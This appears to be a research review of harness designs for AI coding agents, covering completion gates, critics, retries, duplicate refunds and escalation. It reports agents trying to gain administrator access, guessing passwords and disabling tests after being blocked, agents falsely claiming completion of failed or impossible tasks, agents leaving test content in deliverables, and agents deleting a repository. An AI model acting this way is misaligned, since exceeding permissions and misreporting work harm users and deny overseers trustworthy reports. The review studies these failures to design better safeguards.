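- An initial instruction tells the agent at the start to run its finished work, read the output and fix any faults.
- A reminder gives similar advice during the work, after the agent has edited files.
- A completion gate sends the agent a message when it proposes to finish.
- An independent critic, a separate model with a fresh context, tests the finished work and reports any faults to the agent.

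Some of the eight gates prompt the agent to reread or run its changes. Three reject the work outright: "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete." No such pass has run, and the harness sends the message whether the work is right or wrong. It then accepts the agent's next attempt to finish, regardless of what the agent did in between.

These gates therefore reject all finished work once, then accept everything, including work that is still wrong. The "run and check" message includes an instruction to write "unverified" if the agent can't run its work, but the harness would also accept "done". The experiment measures the benefit of another round of work and the resources it uses, but it can't show what a harness would gain by requiring a receipt or a desired-state check.

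The critic does supply evidence. It can run commands in the agent's working environment but isn't allowed to change the work. The run ends if the critic approves. Otherwise, the agent gets the critic's findings and makes one more attempt, which the harness accepts without another review.

### Gains and costs

The table shows the change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points averaged over the seven models, and the cost as a multiple of the baseline. Costs include the critic's work and any revisions.

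| Design | Terminal-Bench: gain | SWE-bench Verified: gain | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench Verified: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminder (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gate that asks for a check (5) | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13 for the best | 1.20 for the best |
| Gate that rejects completion (3) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
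| Independent critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Rejecting the work led to more solved tasks than asking for a check, but it was expensive. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 6 more tasks per hundred runs with the best rejecting gate, and such gates raised costs by 60% to 76%. Each extra solved task therefore cost the same as 10 to 13 ordinary runs, compared with about 1.4 to 4.2 when a critic was used.

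Much of the difference comes from how often each design reopens work. On SWE-bench Verified, about seven in ten runs would have succeeded anyway, so if a gate rejects every first ending, most of the extra effort goes into work that was already finished. The critic sends work back only when it flags a problem. It also ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output tokens cost less than a quarter as much as Qwen3.8-Max's.

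Unlike the gates, the critics also used a different model and a fresh context, and gave the agent a specific fault to correct. Zhang and colleagues did not test these features separately or report false-pass or false-block rates for the critic. Showing the critic the agent's full record as well as its changes raised the critic's own cost by 29% to 43% without consistently improving results.

Two of the gates could also act once 80% of the time limit had passed, even if the agent had not yet proposed to finish. They had the best average results of their kind, perhaps because many runs never reached an ordinary gate. Kimi-K2.7-Code reached the ordinary gate that rejects completion in only 52% of its Terminal-Bench runs. An early message can help an agent that is about to run out of time, but it is then more a time warning than a decision about finished work.

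More reviews raised the score further. With a single review, the agent scored 62.7% on Terminal-Bench at $0.47 per run. It scored 66.1% at $0.77 with up to four rounds of review, and 65.8% at $0.62 with four critics separately reviewing the same version of the work. Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent received all their objections together and revised its work only once.

In a smaller comparison on 18 visual tasks, such as games and interactive pages, people chose between results with and without each design. They preferred results with the early gate that asked for a recheck by a net 2.7 points, and results with the critics by 13.2 to 23.8 points. One model accounts for much of the critics' advantage. With a critic that saw only the task and the changes, Qwen3.8-Max gained 82.8 points, while the other six models gained about 11 on average.

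### How much of the difference could be chance

The task sets are small. Most models' scores move in steps of about 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified, as they would with 28 and 29 tasks run three times each. Whether a single run passes or fails therefore changes a model's score by more than a point.

The tables give no margins of error, but we can estimate them roughly from another study. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which examined when coding agents should stop, tested one model on 178 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It reported a standard error of 2.7 points for a comparison with one new run per task on each side. If Zhang and colleagues' runs vary as much, the standard error would be about 4 points for one model and 1.5 for the average of seven. Chance alone could then easily change a single model's score by 7 points, or the average by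 3. The real uncertainty may be larger, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately included tasks that models solved inconsistently.

By this measure, the rejecting gates probably helped on SWE-bench Verified, where all three gained more than 4 points. Some of the other gates gained less than 2 points, which could be due to chance. It's also not clear that a critic solves more tasks than the best rejecting gate, since their best gains on SWE-bench Verified were almost equal, at 6.6 and 6.2 points. The difference in cost is more certain, at least between designs that cost 1.5 times the baseline and designs that cost barely more than the baseline. A critic can only add to the cost, so the ratio of 1.00 for one critic design probably reflects chance differences in what the agents spent.

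Nearly all the designs also share a baseline for each model. If a model did unusually badly in its baseline runs, every design compared with them would look good. MiniMax-M2.5 gained under all 17 designs on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3.7-Max did the same on Terminal-Bench. Both models may benefit from any kind of verification, but an unlucky baseline would produce the same pattern.

SWE-bench Verified has known faults as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. In one task, the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. All the leading models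 OpenAI tested could also reproduce some original repairs or details of the task descriptions, which suggests they had seen them in training.

Faults like these distort comparisons between gates. An agent can't find a missing name by checking its own work, so even an excellent gate would appear useless on that task. A model that has memorized the original repair might add the name when the harness sends the work back, and the success would be wrongly attributed to the gate.

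### Models that did worse with a gate

The averages include both gains and losses. This table shows each model's lowest and highest change across the eight gates, and how many of its 16 results (eight gates on two benchmarks) fell below the baseline.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Results below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +3.6 to +15.5 | −5.7 to +4.6 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +4.0 to +13.3 | −6.9 to +4.6 | 2 |
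| GLM-5.2 | −3.6 to +3.6 | −2.3 to +13.8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +3.6 to +17.9 | −9.2 to +5.7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −10.7 to +6.0 | 0.0 to +10.3 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −7.1 to +1.2 | −6.9 to +5.7 | 11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −2.4 to +7.1 | +2.3 to +12.6 | 2 |

Of the 112 results, 27 were below the baseline, compared with 5 of 56 for the critics. Many of these losses are small enough to be due to chance, but Kimi's 11 are harder to attribute to chance, even if its baseline score was lucky. Kimi gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified when a critic reviewed its work, so it may be able to use a specific fault report but not a bare request to look again. But a second round of review lowered its Terminal-Bench score from 60.7% to 58.3%, while raising Qwen3.7-Max's from 59.5% to 70.2%.

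### A repair and a broken server

Zhang and colleagues compared individual runs with and without a gate. In one task, MiniMax had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. The pattern passed all the agent's own tests, and the agent declared the task finished. After the gate rejected that claim, the agent ran 26 more tests, which also passed, and then tried a line with the date before the address, where the pattern missed the date. The agent corrected the pattern and passed the benchmark's test. The run without a gate failed because of the same mistake.

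The message contained no information about the fault, so the agent had to find it by trying more cases. In a comparable run with a critic, the critic tried a line of this kind itself and sent the agent the failed example.

In the other run, Kimi had to set up a Git server that publishes two branches as web pages with specified text. The agent reported that it had checked the whole process. A gate then prompted it to run its work as a user would. It wrote a test that pushed changes to both branches, and in later tests it added lines such as "unique main" to the published pages. It left those lines in place and reported that everything worked, but it failed the benchmark's test. In the baseline run, the agent had restored the required text before finishing.

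Zhang and colleagues give no score for the server before the gate, so it may already have had another fault, but the leftover test content was enough to make the result wrong. A desired-state check would have avoided this damage because it only reads the pages. When a gate asks the agent to check, the agent may change what it is delivering. An initial instruction to verify led to similar harm on the same task, when Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the pages.

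Gates can also do harm earlier in a run. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) tested a gate that blocks single actions it expects to fail and asks the agent for a new plan. The gate cut token use by 14–19%, but the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved fell from 49% to 44%. Some blocked actions would have worked, and the new plan did not always lead to a solution.

### How long agents work after a correct patch

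Agents often check their work extensively before a gate requires it. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after they have solved a task. They saved the agent's patch, its set of changes to the project, after every step. After the run, they tested each distinct patch with the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw.

If the first correct patch appears at step F and the agent stops at step S, the *termination lag* is S − F. An agent that solves a task at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of its run.

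The main experiment ran two open models in OpenHands, a harness for coding agents. Each model had one attempt at each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 300 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. In this table, "fix" means the first correct patch. The medians cover solved runs, and the last two rows cover all runs that had a correct patch at some point.

| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
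|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Median step of the fix | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
| Median final step | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
| Median lag in steps | 16 | 18 | 57 | 56 |
| Median share of the run after the fix | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Later edits broke the fix, then the agent restored it | 3% | 10% | 11% | 31% |
| Later edits broke the fix and the run ended unsolved | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

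Two commercial models showed the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified. The median lag was 10 steps (54% of the run) for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6 steps (36%) for GPT-6 Luna. Qwen3-Coder had a lag of 37% in a different harness, so the behaviour doesn't depend on OpenHands.

After the fix, agents spent 48% to 63% of their steps checking it by running tests, writing new ones and building the project, and another 15% to 29% reading files and searching. In most settings, only 2% to 6% of the steps changed the source code again. The exception was Seed-OSS-36B on the harder SWE-bench Pro, at 19%, but that model solved few tasks, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

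In a successful run, a gate that asks for more work therefore extends what was already a long period of checking. In Zhang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, the median agent took 12 to 19 further steps after a rejection, and 4 to 6 after a request to reread its changes. Those steps require more processing than the same number at the start, because the model reads a longer record each time. Laguna's input on SWE-bench Verified grew by a median of 78% between the fix and the end of the run.

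The extra work can also destroy the fix. The 8% on SWE-bench Multilingual corresponds to about six of Qwen3-Coder's runs and about a dozen of Laguna's. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes a Django case in which an agent's patch at turn 34 was identical to the official fix and passed the full test suite. Fourteen steps later, the agent tried to make the same fix again, replaced too large a block of text and deleted a necessary line, so its final submission contained no working fix.

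These counts start when the patch is already correct, so they can show only harm from further work. They also rely on hidden tests, so neither an agent nor a harness could have detected when to stop. To judge whether reopening work is worthwhile, we also need to know how often it repairs a patch that is still wrong.

### Whether later work repairs more than it breaks

Yang and colleagues examined runs in which the agent ran the project's own tests and they passed, which a harness can observe. In about 30% of these runs, the patch still failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Stopping once the project's tests pass would save money but prevent any later repair.

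Researchers replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models to work out what would have happened if the harness had ended each run once the tests passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in the harness mini-SWE-agent, this rule would have saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the score by 1.0 point. The data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

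The effect depends on how often the patch changes after the stopping point and on what those changes do:

change in score from stopping = −(share of runs stopped) × (share of those whose patch later changes) × (net repairs per changed patch)

Qwen3.6 in mini-SWE-agent later changed its patch in 10% of stopped runs, and these changes repaired 7 more patches than they broke per hundred changes. Continuing therefore added only 0.7 successes per hundred stopped runs. In another harness, SWE-agent, the same model changed its patch in 40% of stopped runs and repaired 8 more patches than it broke per hundred changes, so continuing added 3.2 successes per hundred stopped runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, continuing reduced successes because later changes broke 18 more patches than they repaired per hundred changes.

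The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what a rejecting gate achieves. In Zhang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, one version of the gate rejected completion in a user message. On average, agents reached this gate in about 77% of runs and then changed files in about 91% of those. The average gain was 2.1 points. If the whole gain came from those changes, repairs outnumbered breakages by only about 3 per hundred runs in which the agent changed something. Some of the changed files may have been temporary tests, in which case the net gain per real change would be higher.

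The two studies had different results for DeepSeek V4-Flash. It did at least as well as its baseline with every gate Zhang and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified, but Yang and colleagues found its later changes harmful on tasks from the same benchmark. A gate's message may lead an agent to do more useful work than it does unprompted, but the task sets and harnesses also differed, and the gains in the smaller study may be partly due to chance.

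Asking an agent whether it has finished doesn't reliably stop it from working on a patch that is already correct. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6 this after its first passing test, it chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, the patch was already correct.

A harness that reopens work can save the earlier version in case the agent breaks it. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that lets the agent keep working after a patch passes the project's tests. If the agent then changes the patch and never sees the tests pass again, the harness submits the last version that passed. For Qwen3.6 in mini-SWE-agent, this gained at most 0.4 points, so either the agent rarely broke a working patch or its tests missed the damage. In the Git server task, the harness would have to save the server's repositories and published pages as well as the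 code, and it would need a check that could show the earlier version was better.

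## Retries and blocked endings when tools fail or the task is impossible

When a gate refuses an ending and sends the agent back to work, it assumes that more work can help. If a tool has failed, that may not be true. Suppose a company asks an agent to refund a customer $40. The agent proposes to finish, but the harness has no receipt showing that the payment went through. The right response depends on the reason:

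| What happened | What the agent saw | What the account shows | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service was overloaded and rejected the request | An error such as 503 (overloaded) or 429 (too many requests) | No refund | Wait, then send the request again |
| The service made the refund, but its reply got lost | A timeout | One refund | Accept the work |
| The agent lacks permission to make refunds | Error 403 (permission denied) | No refund | End the run as blocked and name the permission needed |

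When a refund appears to fail, the harness needs to check the account to see whether the refund exists, and the error to judge whether a retry could work. If the refund went through and only the reply was lost, retrying will pay the customer twice. Retrying is also useless if the agent lacks permission, but if the service was overloaded, a retry a few seconds later might succeed.

### How a blind retry creates a duplicate

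Suppose the service makes the refund, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. After 30 seconds the payment tool reports a timeout, the agent tries again, and the customer receives $80. If the harness had checked for a refund on that order before the retry, it would have found one and skipped the retry.

The completion gate may not detect the duplicate refund. "A $40 refund exists for this order" is still true after two refunds, so the predicate has to require exactly one. Even then, a check at the end can only detect the second payment after it has gone out. To prevent it, the harness has to check for an existing refund before it retries.

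That check can come too early, because some services show a change only after a delay, as Onedata did. The check would then miss the refund, and the retry would create a duplicate. An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, prevents the duplicate if the service supports it.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined a check and a key in a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. When the outcome of a call is unclear, the wrapper waits and then reads the state. The check can give three answers:

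- **True:** the action took effect, so the wrapper reports success without a retry.
- **False:** the action did not take effect, so the wrapper repeats it with the same key.
- **Unknown:** the state is inconclusive, so the wrapper does not repeat the action, and checks again if it has attempts left.

They tested the wrapper in a simulator with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to enter an invoice and mark it as recorded. The simulator sometimes returned a timeout after an action had started, hid a change for a while, carried out only part of an action or produced a conflict with another change. Each row below compares 25 runs with the wrapper and 25 with blind retries. "Duplicates" is the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action that should have happened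 once.

| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

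On the invoice task with many faults and blind retries, 96% of runs ended in a state that met the requirements, although 76% had repeated an action. A gate that applied the same requirements would have accepted nearly all of these runs.

The comparison probably overstates what the wrapper would add to an ordinary agent, because the baseline prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The samples are also small, and two of the six reductions in duplicates fell just short of statistical significance. The paper doesn't explain why some duplicates remained even with the wrapper, but it acknowledges that a check can read outdated state. The keys should have prevented duplicates in that case, if the simulated tools honoured them.

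A separate test on the customer task compared three versions. Blind retries succeeded in about 58% of runs and created duplicates in about 42%. The full wrapper succeeded in about 72% and created duplicates in about 28%, while a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% and created duplicates in about 20%. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the check, since every retry is another chance for something to go wrong. Never retrying would probably do worse with a service that often rejects requests outright, because a rejected task can only be completed by a second request.

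The wrapper computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the details of the request and a time window. If a company owes a customer two identical payments within the same window, both requests get the same key and the service makes only one payment. A unique number for each intended payment would avoid this.

### The right state without the required steps

A user may also care how the agent reached the result. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on an isolated installation of GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking problems, which are recorded as "issues". Each agent had to create one issue and one report, using the exact text given in the prompt. It also had to read certain files, look through the existing issues first, change nothing else, verify the result and end with a short message in a fixed format.

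The main study planned 1,944 runs with three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. Some runs had no fault. In others, the test software rate-limited requests for one or five seconds, rejected the first three writes, withdrew the agent's permission partway through or returned a forged confirmation that the work had been verified.

Gupta scored the final state separately from the full requirements. Of the 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 1,219 reached the right state, but 318 of those failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final message, and 311 had also skipped required reads. The two failures are linked because the verification tool rejected work with missing reads and a valid final message required a successful verification.

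Injected faults do not explain all of these cases. GPT-4.1 also had fault-free runs in which it could receive only a neutral message. All 32 of those runs with a known outcome reached the right state, but only 17 met every requirement. Of the 318 cases overall, 193 came from GPT-4.1 and 3 from GPT-4o mini, the oldest model.

A gate that enforced every requirement would have refused 26% of the runs that produced the right issue and report. Whether those refusals are false blocks depends on what the skipped steps were for. Here the prompt already contained the correct text, so the agent didn't need the files to produce it. But if an agent must get a manager's approval before making a refund, a correct account balance doesn't make up for skipping that step. An operator should write separate conditions for the state and the procedure, and decide which missing steps block completion and which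 are only recorded. A retry can't always fix a skipped step, because an agent can't get advance approval for a refund it has already made.

Gupta, the study's only author, constructed the tasks, which cover only three kinds of incident. A second checking program agreed with the first on all 1,879 outcomes, but both used the same recorded observations. No person validated the automatic labels, and the code and full records are not public.

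### Advice after a refused ending

When an agent tried to finish with a step missing, Gupta's harness could refuse once and give it another turn. Some agents received a neutral message telling them to "take one more ordinary turn". Others received advice that listed the unfinished steps, named the verification tool and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

| Model | Full success, neutral message | Full success, detailed advice | Difference in matched runs, in points | Range allowing for unknown outcomes |
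|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 of 216 | 124 of 216 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 of 212 | 101 of 210 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 of 200 | 73 of 198 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

The difference is calculated only from matched pairs of runs in which both outcomes are known, so it may not equal the gap between the two success rates. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, the effect is unclear because of the missing outcomes.

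GPT-4o mini succeeded only with the neutral message in 20 pairs and only with the advice in 2. In all 20, the agent had run into a rate limit of one or five seconds. After receiving the advice, it called none of the six tools it still had available and reported that the task was incomplete. The report was true, but the agent had given up because of a fault that would clear within seconds.

The last sentence of the advice may have caused this, but a small follow-up was inconclusive. On 12 selected cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 9 with the full advice, 11 without its last sentence and 12 with the neutral message. Results also varied between identical runs. In the main study, the model attempted each of 36 rate-limited cases twice with the advice, and the two outcomes differed in 14 cases.

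The harness may be able to handle a rate limit without involving the model. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, Gupta had the harness wait and repeat a rejected call once, and 46 of 48 rate-limited runs succeeded. The neutral message did equally well. With neither the retry nor the message, 21 of 48 runs succeeded.

Advice can harm newer models too. In a separate study of GPT-6.1 Sol, success was 7.91 points lower with the detailed advice than with a neutral message. All 17 losses occurred when the service had rejected several writes in a row.

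Gupta then revised the policy so that the harness recovered from some faults automatically and its advice included information about earlier calls. For example, if GitLab had created an issue but the agent never saw the reply, the harness could give the agent the issue's number. With this advice, GPT-4o mini reached the right state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with the same automatic recovery and a neutral message. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost no room to improve because they had already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome.

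On six new but related tasks, the revised advice raised GPT-4o mini's total from 142 to at least 161 of 192. When a reply was lost, the agent succeeded in 46 of 48 cases with the issue numbers in the advice and 47 of 48 without them. Without them, the advice still included other information about the calls, so it may be enough to tell the agent that its write took effect. The harness can do this only if it received the reply itself; otherwise, it has to read the state.

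### Agents that continue after they are blocked

When an agent can't get the permission it needs, "blocked" is the correct final status. Gupta still scores such a run as a failure, since the task remains undone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark that also scores whether the ending was appropriate. They took 102 software repair tasks and introduced faults into the working environment. If the source folder was read-only, the agent was supposed to report the problem and ask for help. If it could edit the code but not run the tests, it was supposed to save its repair and report it as unverified. If a call would fail once or twice and then work, the agent was supposed to retry it.

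For faults that would not clear, a program marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to know what was wrong. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached this point by step 5. By then the system had blocked its edit, shown that the administrator owned the folder and blocked a change to the folder's permissions. The agent kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when it had used all 80 of its steps.

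Eight models attempted the tasks with and without an escalation tool. Using the tool ended the run and sent a person a ticket describing the problem and the help needed. These are the results for barriers that only outside help could remove:

| | Ordinary tools | With the escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
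| Runs that continued until they reached a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

With ordinary tools, agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after an average of about 7.5 steps, but they usually did not act on it. The unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. All those that the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

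Even without the escalation tool, the agents could end honestly by marking their work as unverified with the ordinary completion tool. The escalation tool also came with instructions to hand over persistent problems, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

Some models rarely sent tickets. Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, sent one in only 19.7% of runs with a persistent barrier. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the harness that looked for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. When it found one, it prompted the agent to consider what work was still possible and offered a partly completed ticket. On 102 other tasks, the model escalated 42.5% of blocked runs with the monitor, up from 16.3% without it. After a valid ticket, the harness removed the barrier and let the agent continue. The agent eventually solved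 21.8% of blocked tasks, up from 7.6%, and results on tasks without a fault hardly changed.

Making it easier to stop can also lead agents to stop too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated without repairing anything, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but this drop could be due to chance.

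A harness should therefore accept "blocked" as a final status but require evidence for it, as it does for "done". For the read-only folder, it can require a record of the refused edit and then independently test whether the agent's account has write access. For the refund, it can look up the agent's permissions. If the barrier is still there, the run ends as blocked and a person can deal with the cause. If the barrier is gone, the harness returns the work to the agent. Retrying against a real barrier uses up time and, as calculated earlier, gives a weak gate more chances to pass unfinished work.

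The person who takes over also needs to know what the agent has already done. A GPT-5.6 Terra judge rated 3,149 of the tickets and found that 74.1% contained enough information to act on. Nearly all named the barrier and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. In the refund example, a ticket that left out an earlier timeout could lead a colleague to pay the customer again.

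### Recognising an impossible task before work begins

Some tasks are impossible from the start, and an early check can save the agent from attempting them. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, 27 of them impossible. Before the agent started, a model inspected the files and open windows, searched the web if necessary and judged whether the task was feasible.

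This check refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the 334 feasible ones, though the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 0.9%. A correct refusal cost less than one cent in model calls. The seven impossible tasks that the check missed took an average of 31 steps and cost an average of 37 cents each, and the agent falsely claimed to have completed all seven.

On 14 tasks, the early check used up its 20 turns without reaching a verdict, and the system treated those tasks as feasible without flagging the uncertainty. The check was also supposed to leave the computer unchanged, but it had tools that could change it, and in one run it left a temporary file on the desktop.

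Once work began, the agent had a tool for declaring failure, but it never used it in about 9,100 model calls. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success. In one of those 64, its reasoning included "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", but it then reported the task as done. A smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, though it solved only about 31% of them. Many of the models that Chen and colleagues tested did use the escalation tool, perhaps because of its instructions. Offering a way to report failure may therefore not be enough.

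Kumar and colleagues also built an alarm that detects signs of trouble during a run, such as unusually long outputs and phrases like "not working". At one setting, it flagged 42.3% of failed runs, a median of 31 steps before they ended, and 6.6% of successful ones. The alarm is a poor basis for stopping runs, because at a slightly more sensitive setting, stopping flagged runs would have saved 28.3% of the output tokens but lowered the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. When the researchers reran 70 failed tasks and had a stronger model step in after an alarm, 23 succeeded, though some of these might have succeeded on any second try.

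These results come from one agent system and one benchmark. The alarm also did badly on short runs where the agent made a mistake and quickly reported success. It caught none of the failures on document tasks, so the harness would still need to check the document itself when the agent proposes to finish.
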